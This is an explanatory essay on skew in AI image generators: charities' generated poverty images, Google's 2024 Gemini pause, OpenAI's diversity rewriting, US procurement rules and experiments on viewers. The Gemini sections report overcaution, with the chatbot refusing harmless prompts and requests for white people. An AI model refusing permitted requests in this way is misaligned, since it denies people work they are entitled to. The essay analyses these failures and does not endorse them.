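Aid organisations have practical reasons to use generated images. Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge that a professional photo shoot can cost thousands of dollars and take days to organise, while generating an image takes minutes. Nobody has to give consent, and survivors of violence do not have to pose.

The World Health Organization (WHO) ran an anti-tobacco campaign that included an AI-generated picture of a Black child in dirty clothes in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". WHO told NPR that it had used Midjourney to avoid exposing real children to tobacco or stigmatising them as starving. It said most of the campaign's pictures were not AI-generated and agreed that generated images can spread stereotypes.

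WHO's argument is good for the individual child, since no real child had to stand in that field or will later find the picture online. But a stereotype affects everyone who resembles the person pictured, and consent protects only the person in the photograph. Generated pictures don't solve this problem and may make it worse, because an organisation can make more of them when it doesn't have to find a child and ask a parent.

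The case for AI-generated images is stronger in places where cameras can't go. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes an exhibition in which an Australian law firm used AI to illustrate former detainees' accounts of offshore detention camps. Unlike stock images of poverty, these pictures were based on testimony. Amnesty International withdrew AI-generated pictures of protests after critics said they endangered its credibility. It said it had wanted to avoid exposing real protesters. Blurring faces in real photographs would also have protected the protesters, and Amnesty could still have used the photographs as evidence.

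Alenichev calls AI-generated charity pictures "poverty porn 2.0". "Poverty porn" is the long-standing practice of raising money with degrading photographs of poor people. The phrase "poverty porn 2.0" also appears in the full title of *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025). Alenichev has collected hundreds of AI images used by aid agencies, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025). The United Nations removed a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after The Guardian asked about it.

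The largest count comes from *Artificial Authenticity*, a University of East Anglia report on 171 AI images from 17 organisations. Nearly 70 percent looked like photographs, and 51, or 30 percent, were about poverty, often with children. The report calls poverty "overwhelmingly dominant", according to Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026). That overstates a share of 30 percent, and many of these organisations exist to fight poverty. To show that AI has made charity pictures worse, the researchers would also need to count the same organisations' ordinary photographs. An earlier study found biased portrayals in real photographs too, roughly 1,000 of them from the World Bank and other organisations, many showing vulnerable-looking Black children.

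The organisations had labelled 85 percent of the images as AI-generated. The share is probably lower among charities in general, because researchers can find labelled images much more easily than convincing unlabelled ones. Emma Bracegirdle, founder of the charity film-maker The Saltways, found that smaller charities in particular were using AI images regularly. Her May 2026 article is titled *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*.

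Charity Digital reports that 16.4 percent of charities surveyed by The Saltways used AI images. Bracegirdle's *AI-generated imagery in the charity sector…we need to talk* gives the number of respondents as 116, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be between about 10 and 24 percent. The Saltways sells the filming that AI would replace.

Labels did not stop the criticism. Of more than 400 public comments on the campaigns, 141 were about AI ethics and authenticity, 122 about the quality of the pictures and only 80 about the cause. It is unclear how much of this distraction was due to AI, because there are no comments on similar campaigns with photographs for comparison. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), an article from the British network of aid organisations, advises charities to avoid photorealism and to let the people depicted help write the prompts and approve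 the pictures. An illustration still protects people's privacy but does not look like photographic evidence. Letting the people depicted approve the pictures addresses stereotypes more directly than labelling, which discloses how a picture was made but does not change it.

Stock-picture sites also sell generated images of poverty, which a charity can buy without writing a prompt. Joaquín Abela, who runs the stock site Freepik, says it can do nothing if customers want such pictures, but Freepik chooses which pictures to accept and which to show first in searches for "poverty". IBT's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* asks charities to refuse such images, arguing that the market will disappear without buyers.

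## Google's 2024 pause of Gemini images of people

Providers know about skews like those in pictures of doctors, criminals and aid workers, and some have tried to correct them. Google tried with its chatbot Gemini, which began making images in early February 2024. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniform, and complaining that it would not draw white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people, and took six months to restore the feature.

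In July 2025 President Trump cited pictures like these in an executive order limiting which AI models the federal government may buy. The rules that followed are mainly about text.

### Three weeks in February

Google launched the feature three weeks before 23 February, using an image model called Imagen 2, according to *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the pause to the public.

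One early complaint came from a former Google employee, who posted results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that seemed to show mostly or only people of colour, according to The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). Right-wing accounts took up the criticism and asked Gemini for images of historical figures. The images that drew attention included a Black woman as an American founding father and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era soldiers, according to AP News' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* (2024). AP could not verify which prompts had produced them.

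The Verge ran its own tests on 21 February. On a desktop computer, Gemini refused to draw German soldiers of the Nazi period or "an American president from the 1800s". On the mobile app, another staff member got images of German soldiers with the error that users had described. A request for "the Founding Fathers" returned almost exclusively white men. But "a US senator from the 1800s" returned what looked like Black and Native American women, in a set that Gemini described as "diverse", although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Google may already have been changing the system that day, which would explain why one of the prompts that had embarrassed the company still worked and others no longer did.

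The evidence that Gemini refused to generate images of white people is weaker. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes one user who said they had tried and failed to get a picture of a "Caucasian male". *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Gemini refused attempts to create images of strictly white people. Neither article reports how often this happened, or how often Gemini refused the same request for other groups.

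In its first statement, on 21 February, Google called a wide range of people "generally a good thing" but admitted to historical inaccuracies. It paused images of people the next morning, and Raghavan gave his explanation a day later. The following week, a letter leaked to the press in which the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". Hetzner describes this as an admission of favouritism toward ethnic minorities, but in the sentences Hetzner quotes, Pichai doesn't say whom the bias favoured.

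Gemini resumed generating images of people with a newer model, Imagen 3. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement to 28 August. Paying subscribers got an early version in English, according to Google's *New in Gemini*, while free users had to wait longer, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. Gemini would not draw children, photorealistic and identifiable individuals, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

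Those limits affect pictures of war and aid. A generator that won't draw children can't produce the suffering children used in charity advertising, but it also can't show a refugee family with children. A ban on gore makes sanitised images of war more likely. Google said it had improved its tests and safeguards, but its announcement included no figures for historical accuracy or for the variety of people shown.

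### Google's two causes

Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

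The first fault, which produced false pictures, and the second, which produced refusals, may have made each other worse. A user who asks for a Swedish woman, wanting a white woman, and gets someone else can normally add the word "white". If the filter treats that word as sensitive, the user has no way to correct the first fault. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should return exactly that, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

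Raghavan said the model became more cautious "over time" but didn't explain why. A model doesn't normally become more cautious by itself after its release. Somebody must have changed its training, instructions or filters, perhaps in response to earlier complaints.

AP News tested Gemini for over-caution on 23 February. Gemini declined to make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square, in one case citing a wish to avoid the "trivialization of sensitive topics". Google had switched off all images of people the day before, which may explain the refusals, since protests are hard to depict without people. The stated reason suggests that a filter for sensitive subjects was also at work, but the test can't show what Gemini would have refused a week earlier.

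### One instruction, two prompts

A simple rule can improve one picture and falsify another. Suppose a provider tells its prompt-rewriting software to do the following: if a prompt leaves a person's ethnicity open, choose white, Black, East Asian, South Asian or Middle Eastern at random, each with equal probability. One draw might give these results:

"a doctor" → "a South Asian doctor"

"a German soldier in 1943" → "a South Asian German soldier in 1943"

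Suppose the generator draws 90 of every 100 doctors as white without the rule, and about 20 with it. An auditor could object that 20 is too few for the United States, where more than half of doctors are white, but none of the pictures is false, because all five groups include doctors.

The prompt for a soldier doesn't name an ethnicity either, so the software applies the same rule. About 80 of 100 pictures then show men of ethnicities rarely found in that army. A user who asks for four pictures would get four white soldiers only about once in 625 attempts (0.2⁴ = 0.0016).

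Neither prompt includes an ethnic label. The first leaves ethnicity open, but the nationality and date in the second determine it almost completely. Software that checks only for an ethnic label will miss this.

Switching the rule off for every prompt about the past would remove accurate depictions along with inaccurate ones. Two Black men served in the US Senate in the 1870s, so a large set of images of nineteenth-century senators can accurately include an occasional Black man, but no women served in the Senate that century. The software has to use facts about the Senate to make this distinction, and a language model large enough to run a chatbot can probably supply them.

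### What Google confirmed about the mechanism

In its explanation, Google mentioned only "tuning", which could mean a written instruction to the chatbot, further training of the image model, or both. Many people assume that Gemini's software secretly added words such as "diverse" to users' prompts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, confirmed the aim but not the method. He wrote that Google designs its image generation to "reflect our global user base", that it would continue to do so for open-ended prompts, and that historical contexts needed more nuance, according to Morris.

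There is some evidence that Gemini rewrote users' prompts. It described the senators it generated as "diverse", which suggests that the language model, and not only the image model, was contributing to the diversity of the images. Morris also quotes a user who found that asking for more historically accurate founding fathers made the results less accurate. This could happen if a rewriting step added a longer description when the prompt was longer, but it could also be chance. Urman and colleagues later collected rewritten prompts from Imagen 4, so a successor of Gemini's image model certainly had such a step. This evidence doesn't establish whether Gemini rewrote prompts in February 2024.

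The length of the pause also doesn't show whether the problem was in a written instruction or in the model itself. An engineer can edit an instruction in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer, so six months might point to the model. But Google also replaced Imagen 2 with Imagen 3 and built new tests in that time, and it had good reason to be careful after such an embarrassment.

A correction is easier for outsiders to check if it is a written instruction, because the provider can publish it and they can see that it makes no exception for historical subjects. A correction made through training leaves no such text, so outsiders can find it only by auditing the images.

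### OpenAI did it first

OpenAI's approach is better documented than Google's. On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that describe people without specifying race or gender, according to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI made the change in the software around the model and said it was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. Within days, a user making a storyboard complained on OpenAI's forum that a character's ethnicity changed from one image to the next.

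By late 2023, GPT-4's standing instructions for writing image descriptions included a rule to specify each person's gender and ancestry, and to give the different ancestries "EQUAL probability". Derek Leben obtained the instructions and published an account of them with Vincent Conitzer in February 2024, the month of the Gemini affair. Leben and Conitzer reported that the rule had disappeared a month after Leben found it. Instructions extracted from a chatbot are imperfect evidence, because a chatbot can reproduce its instructions inaccurately.

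Users saw results that fit such a rule. In January 2024 a developer asked DALL-E 3 for a girl named Kate cooking with friends, and the rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The practice seems to have continued after the rule ended, because DALL-E 3 was still giving members of one family different ethnicities when Urman and colleagues tested it in January 2025. ChatGPT and the API may have had separate instructions, or the model that rewrote the prompts may have learned to do this.

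OpenAI and Google also aimed at different benchmarks: the world's population, Google's users, and equal probability for each ancestry on a list. More than half of humanity lives in Asia, so a generator that reflected the world's population would draw mostly Asian doctors. Choosing equally among the five groups in the example above would make only 40 percent of the doctors East or South Asian. None of the three benchmarks suits images of a German army, an American hospital and a Nigerian school alike.

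Complaints have continued. In September 2025, a user of Adobe's Firefly generator reported unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. Another forum member, labeled a community expert on Adobe's site, described similar experiences and suggested writing more detailed prompts about ethnicity. These individual reports show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

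Providers now disclose somewhat more. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2025 that its generator's demographic choices might not match particular cultures or places, and said that the system should follow a user's explicit preferences. Programmers who use OpenAI's current interface also receive the rewritten text in a field named "revised_prompt", so they can compare the added ethnicity with what they asked for. In its August 2024 announcement, Google told users that they "remain in control of the creative process" and could ask for changes, but it did not describe any diversity instruction, old or new.

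### Black slave traders in Midjourney

Similar errors can occur without any known correction for diversity. Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens, who had asked Midjourney for Black doctors treating white children, also asked it 100 times for a "British slave trader", as they describe in Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader*. The traders were Black in 96 of the images. Most were men posing like chief executives, with chains that served as both jewellery and restraints. The prompt "British slave owner" produced Black owners in 81 of 100 images. "British Empire colonizes Africa" showed Black people on both sides, waving the British flag together, with an elephant and no sign of conflict. "King Leopold II of Belgium colonizes Congo" produced a Black Leopold.

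These pictures are historically wrong in the same way as the Gemini soldiers, but the causes probably differ. A rule that gave five ethnic groups equal probability would make about 20 of 100 slave traders Black, and almost never 96. The near-uniform result suggests that Midjourney had learned to associate the word "slave" with Black people and applied that association to everyone in the picture, as it had applied "Black African" to the children as well as the doctors.

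The mix of people across several images is therefore a rough test of the cause. A rule for diversity should produce a variety of people, while a learned association should produce nearly the same kind of person each time. The widely shared images of German soldiers showed a variety of people, which fits Google's account. A single picture of a Black Viking could result from either cause.

The researchers see the Gemini and Midjourney pictures as part of one long history of misrepresentation, and doubt that technical fixes can end it. They point out that a writer who wants to blame slavery on Africans could use such images. The pictures could mislead readers in the same way whatever their cause, but the fixes differ. Google could remove or limit its tuning, whereas Midjourney would have to weaken an association that its model had learned from millions of pictures.

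### Several different errors

Critics used "bias" for everything that went wrong with Gemini. The categories from audits separate the cases.

| Case | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniform | Flaw; representational bias against the historical record | Such soldiers were practically absent |
| Women as US senators of the 1800s | Flaw; representational bias against the historical record | No woman sat in the Senate before 1922 |
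| "An American woman" drawn almost only as women of colour | Representational bias against the population | Each picture is possible, but the set is skewed |
| Refusal to draw a white person | Over-blocking | The request is legitimate |
| Black "British slave traders" in chains worn as jewellery | Flaw; representational and presentational bias | Both the people and their portrayal are wrong |

The pictures of American women differ from those of the soldiers because a single picture of an American woman of colour is accurate. The Verge similarly describes the task as representing a diverse real group in a small batch of invented portraits. A batch of four can easily look skewed by chance. If 40 percent of American women are women of colour, an unbiased generator would produce four women of colour in a row about once in 40 attempts (0.4⁴ = 0.026). Among thousands of users, some would see this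 on the first day, and they would be the most likely to post it. A long series of such results is better evidence of a skew, and the former employee posted several.

A single refusal to draw a white man is over-blocking. If Gemini refused to draw white people more often than other groups, its refusals were also biased, as Kandinsky's were. Showing this would have required pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "a white chess player" and "a Black chess player", with perhaps 50 attempts at each. Nobody can run that test now because Google has since replaced the system.

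The Verge observes that a picture of a diverse nineteenth-century Senate hides how the United States kept women and most Black men out of power. A generator that corrects today's skew by depicting the past inaccurately can therefore conceal the discrimination that helped cause the skew.

### Ideology, a crude remedy or missing context

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI and the network where the outrage began, saw ideology in the images and called Google's programming "racist" and "anti-civilizational". He and others also pointed to political posts by Krawczyk, but those posts don't show who wrote the tuning or why it ignored history. Gemini's refusals are better evidence of ideology. Randomly varying ethnicity would not make Gemini reject a request for a white man, so if it really accepted the same request for other groups, someone had treated whiteness as a special case. Even then,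 the cause could have been a safety filter meant to catch white-supremacist prompts.

The Verge's result for the founding fathers is some evidence against a deliberate plan to avoid white people, unless Google had already patched that prompt. Google also withdrew the feature within about two days of the main wave of complaints. A company that wanted such historical images would presumably have defended them.

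The tuning still involved a value judgement. Google decided that images of an unspecified doctor should show a range of ethnic groups, which is a choice about how to portray society, and made that choice for everyone who used Gemini without showing them the rule. The pollster Nate Silver called the affair a warning about giving a handful of AI engineers so much power. His point holds whatever the engineers believed, and it applies equally to a company that leaves the defaults alone and gives users images of doctors who are nearly all white.

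Others describe the tuning as a crude remedy for a real problem. The Verge recounts a 2023 *Washington Post* investigation which found that the prompt "a productive person" produced only white and almost only male figures, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of colour. Google knew about the problem by 2022, when the researchers who built the first Imagen wrote that they would not release a public demonstration, partly because of concerns about social bias. By 2024, competition with OpenAI had given Google more reason to release its image generators.

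A real skew explains why Google intervened, but the failure to use context best explains why it intervened so badly. Google admitted this failure, which fits both the mixture of people in the soldier images and the success of an equal-probability rule on prompts like "a doctor". Some of Gemini's critics agreed. The person who posted the images of German soldiers wrote that portraying diversity is good in certain cases, but that Gemini did it without nuance. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, was less forgiving, telling AP News that accurate or unoffensive results should be "a fairly low bar" for a company with so much data.

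Missing context explains the refusals less well. Google's second cause explains refusals in general, but not why users noticed so many about white people. The ideological reading remains most plausible for those refusals, although the evidence is also weakest for them.

### Does diversity cost accuracy?

The conflict between diversity and accuracy depends on how well the software can tell prompts that leave ethnicity open from historical prompts with only one accurate answer. Suppose that of 1,000 requests for pictures of people, 950 are open and 50 are historical. Applying the five-group rule from the earlier example to all of them falsifies about 80 percent of the historical pictures, or 40. Now suppose the software has a check that sorts both kinds of prompt correctly 95 percent of the time.

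| | False historical pictures | Open requests left with the old skew |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 950 |
| Rule for every prompt | 40 | 0 |
| Rule with a 95 percent accurate check | 2 | About 48 |

The check removes 95 percent of the errors and loses 5 percent of the benefit. A check no better than chance would leave 20 false pictures and 475 uncorrected requests. With such a check, a provider could reduce either number only by raising the other.

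In OpenAI's own measurements, the generator in GPT-4o drew a somewhat smaller share of men than DALL-E 3 and was also more accurate on historical prompts, so greater diversity does not require less accuracy. This is only one comparison between two systems that differ in many ways, and the gain in diversity was in gender, whereas Gemini's worst errors were about race.

Rewriting prompts can also reduce users' control over the image. In an experiment that Microsoft Research summarised in 2024, 1,891 people wrote more than 18,000 prompts to try to reproduce target images. Automatic rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58 percent, according to Popular AI. The participants knew which picture they wanted, as a history teacher might, and the added details made the results less like it. The study didn't test details about ethnicity separately, and someone with only a vague idea of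 the picture may well benefit from rewriting.

Some prompts will stay ambiguous however good the check becomes. A user who asks for "a Viking" could want the image for a museum panel or for a school play poster, where the cast may look like anyone. The software can't infer which from two words. It could ask the user or show them the rewritten prompt before drawing, and either would have revealed the ethnicity added to the German soldiers prompt before the image was made.

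The original skew seems to have persisted, since Google's Nano Banana Pro still generated white volunteers in Africa by default in December 2025. This would be consistent with Google becoming more cautious about correcting race after 2024, but Google has not said that it did, and the result could have other causes.

### An executive order about pictures that regulates text

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It gives the examples of a major AI model that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings" in images, and a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. The order doesn't name any company, but the first example matches the complaints about Gemini.

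The order attributes the historical images to training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. Google had given a narrower explanation, that its tuning overlooked cases where showing a range of people made no sense. The order's description of DEI in AI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read literally, this covers the images of varied doctors as well as those of German soldiers, although only the soldier images are inaccurate. None of the order's three examples concerns a skew in the other direction, such as a generator that draws nearly all chief executives as white men.

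The order requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is that a model must be truthful when users seek factual information and must prioritise "historical accuracy". The second is that a model must be neutral, and developers must not intentionally build in ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Under this exception, a developer could argue that a diversity instruction complies if the user can read it, but a hidden instruction would be much harder to defend. The order also allows vendors to meet the second principle by disclosing their system prompts.

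The binding rules mostly don't cover image generators. The order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses", which excludes models that output only pictures. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance for agencies in December 2025 as Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). His office oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum applies to any LLM that an agency buys, except in national security systems. For other models, agencies must consider whether to apply the requirements. For tools that generate images or voices, they must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request from the vendor.

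An agency that buys a stand-alone image generator must therefore consider the principles and perhaps ask for documents, but need not require compliance. Gemini is an LLM chatbot that also generates images, so the contract must address the principles, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether they cover the images. The first principle applies to prompts that seek "factual information or analysis". A request for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 for a training manual might qualify, but a request for a picture of a doctor for a leaflet probably would not.

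Vendors of LLMs must supply an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. Such a request would have uncovered OpenAI's equal-probability rule, and might have shown whether Gemini had one. Vought dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second principle, which leaves a more general ban on favouring "ideological dogmas".

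### The contract terms since October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, turned the principles into a contract clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have covered image generators because it applied the principles to AI systems in general. Two later versions changed the scope and wording.

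| Version | Applies to | Duty of the contractor | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | AI systems | Make "commercial efforts" to comply | "Historical accuracy"; no favouring of dogmas such as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" |
| June 2026 draft | LLMs | Ensure compliance | "Historical accuracy"; no favouring of "ideological dogmas" |
| Final clause | LLMs, and products where an LLM is a material feature | Make "reasonable efforts" | "Accuracy"; the ban on ideological judgements is gone |

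The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out that the June draft was stricter than the first because contractors would have had to guarantee the result. The draft would also have barred them from introducing ideological judgements through means that included the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, according to another law firm, Venable (2026). Those are the main places where a provider could add a correction for diversity.

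Both civil-liberties groups and industry objected. On 3 August 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the research group Upturn asked GSA to remove the principles, according to EPIC (2026). They argued that GSA had not explained how developers should implement or measure "historical accuracy" and "objectivity", so it could judge compliance by its own benchmarks, and an administration could use this power to push developers toward its politics. A contractor that failed to comply could lose the contract and have to pay for the system's removal.

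The objection about measurement is stronger for text than for pictures. It is hard to define an objective answer about the causes of a war, but fairly easy to write 200 image prompts for historical groups whose make-up is known and count the errors, as OpenAI does on a smaller scale. Measuring bias in pictures is harder for prompts like "a doctor", because people disagree about which result would be unbiased.

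Companies worried more about being held responsible for other firms' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received over 75 comments. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs models from several developers, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality. In July, the software industry group BSA had asked GSA to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts" and to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed government tests.

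GSA conceded much of this. Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to ensure that the model prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. That requirement no longer includes the word "historical", which had connected the drafts to the Gemini pictures. If an agency ends a contract over a violation, the contractor's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25 percent of the affected order.

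The government can still test a model automatically for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request, although the clause no longer lists them. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes outputs substantially more biased or less truthful, or that degrades performance. They might have to report a gradual rise in refusals like the one Google described, if they noticed it.

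Most commentators were relieved. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for political misuse, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported tests for bias but objected to the clause on "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological. If software adds an ethnicity to a prompt for "a doctor", the addition is certainly unsolicited. People disagreed over Gemini about whether such additions are ideological, and the clause lets the government decide.

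Whether the clause covers an image generator now depends on how large a part of the product is a language model. It applies to chatbots, assistants and other products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That includes a chatbot that generates images but not an image model with a simple text encoder. An image model that uses an LLM only to rewrite prompts is a borderline case.

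The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's normal regulations, so the agency could use it before completing a formal rule. GSA also planned to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of government-wide contracts. The formal rulemaking was still to come in late November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). Vought's memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless his office extends it, but the executive order has no end date.

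## What viewers learn from skewed images, and what mix they prefer

Google and its critics both assumed that generated pictures affect what people believe. In experiments, people who look at a skewed set of pictures often shift their answers in the direction of the skew a few minutes later. There is little evidence about whether the shift lasts.

Survey results on what mix people want are less clear than the headlines suggest. In the most detailed survey, American participants rarely chose equal numbers of women and men, but only about a quarter chose a mix that exactly matched their own estimate of the real one.

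### Two and a half minutes of financial managers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) first showed, without using generated images, that people can pick up a model's bias. People judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time when the correct share was 50 percent. A model trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time. New participants then gave their own answer for each group of faces before seeing the model's. They chose "more sad" about 50 percent of the time at the start and 61 percent by the last block of trials.

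In a test with real AI images, Glickman and Sharot prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A color photo of a financial manager, headshot, high-quality". Of the 100 images it produced, 85 showed white men. In the United States, only 44 percent of financial managers are men of any race.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 trials, they saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black) and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then viewed the generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, for two and a half minutes in total. The control group viewed fractals (abstract patterns). Everyone then repeated the first task.

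The group that saw the managers chose white men 32.4 percent of the time before seeing them and 38.2 percent after. The control group's rate went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The two groups' changes differed by 7 points, a moderate effect of 0.46 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 1 to 13 points, but a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the result. More than half of the increase came from participants choosing Asian women less often, while the share of white women barely changed.

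It is less clear that the participants became less accurate. If 80 percent of America's male financial managers are white, white men hold about 35 percent of these jobs. Participants chose white men 3 points less often than that before seeing the pictures and 3 points more often afterwards. But they were asked who was *most likely* to be a financial manager, and the correct answer to that question would be the same group every time. The experiment shows that the pictures moved people's choices toward white men, but it can't show how far their beliefs about the workforce changed.

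Some participants may also have guessed the study's purpose, because they saw a long series of pictures labelled as financial managers and were then asked the same question about financial managers again. The control group saw fractals, which gave no such hint. A control group that saw equal numbers of women and men as managers would have been a better comparison.

### Six pictures and a percentage

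AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) compared skewed pictures with varied ones in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They ran four preregistered experiments in which American participants each viewed six AI-generated faces and then estimated a percentage. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

| Question | Skewed pictures | Varied pictures | Effect of skewed pictures | Effect of varied pictures |
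|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of American chefs, dietitians or journalists are white? | All white | Six different races | Not significant | Lower estimates |
| What share of American accountants, mathematicians or tailors are men? | All men | Half women | Higher estimates | Lower estimates |
| What share of Middle Eastern men have beards? | All bearded | Varied facial hair | Higher estimates | Lower estimates |
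| What share of Middle Eastern women cover their heads? | All covered | Half uncovered | Higher estimates | Lower estimates |

According to the abstract, skewed faces increase "racial and gender biases", but the experiment on race in occupations showed no significant increase. People may already have assumed that most American journalists are white, so they would have learned little from seeing six more white faces.

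AlDahoul and colleagues treat a lower estimate as less biased. This is right only if people's estimates were too high at first. If 90 percent of tailors in some country were men, pictures with equal numbers of women and men would make people's estimates there less accurate. The question about head coverings has no single useful answer, because customs differ so much between Middle Eastern countries.

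The researchers also asked about the relevant trait, such as gender or facial hair, after every picture. This drew attention to what they were measuring, so the effects may be larger than those of pictures people scroll past.

Telling participants that an artist, rather than AI, had made the pictures made no significant difference. But in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces, people picked up less of the model's bias when they believed its answers came from a person. The tasks may explain the different results, since people might expect a computer to be better at judging emotions, whereas a picture of a tailor doesn't answer a question. If the result for pictures holds, labeling them as AI-generated won't stop viewers from learning a skew.

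### Fifty pictures and a test of associations

Stereotyped pictures had no such effect in the larger series of experiments that Sim, Brigham and colleagues report in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*. The 1,881 American participants believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts from a menu, and most groups saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women.

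Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. A positive score means that someone sorted faster when "he" and "genius" shared a key than when "she" and "genius" did, a sign that they associate brilliance more strongly with men. The table gives the average scores.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
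| Four of four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four match the stereotype (the fourth picked at random) | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| None match the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score, and pictures with equal numbers of women and men did not lower it. Pictures that reversed the stereotype, with female physicists and male nurses, lowered it in Study 1. Sim and colleagues count Study 2 as a replication, but the drop there was barely significant, and only in comparison with the group that saw no pictures. The effect disappeared in Study 3.

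Averaged over the three studies, reversed pictures lowered the score by about 0.04 compared with pictures of objects. Individual scores typically vary by about 0.35, and a drop this small could be due to chance. Sim and colleagues ran Study 3 in February 2025 and suggest that people may have been tired of news about diversity at the time. A simpler explanation is that the true effect is very small or absent. None of the pictures changed participants' stated beliefs about gender and genius.

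These results are compatible with those of the other experiments. Glickman and Sharot showed viewers images of financial managers and then asked about financial managers, and AlDahoul and colleagues did the same with beards. Sim and colleagues showed physicists and nurses but measured an association with brilliance in general. Viewers seem to learn something about the kind of person they have just seen, but there is little evidence that this spreads to broader ideas about women and men.

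### What lasts for three days

The effects of AI images in these experiments were all measured minutes after exposure. Glickman and Sharot write that whether the bias lasts has yet to be tested. Sim and colleagues retested some participants about ten weeks later, but the main text of their paper doesn't give the result.

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from ordinary pictures. *Online images amplify gender bias* describes an experiment in which 423 Americans used Google to find either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations, then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. Those who searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that an implicit association test still showed a bias three days later.

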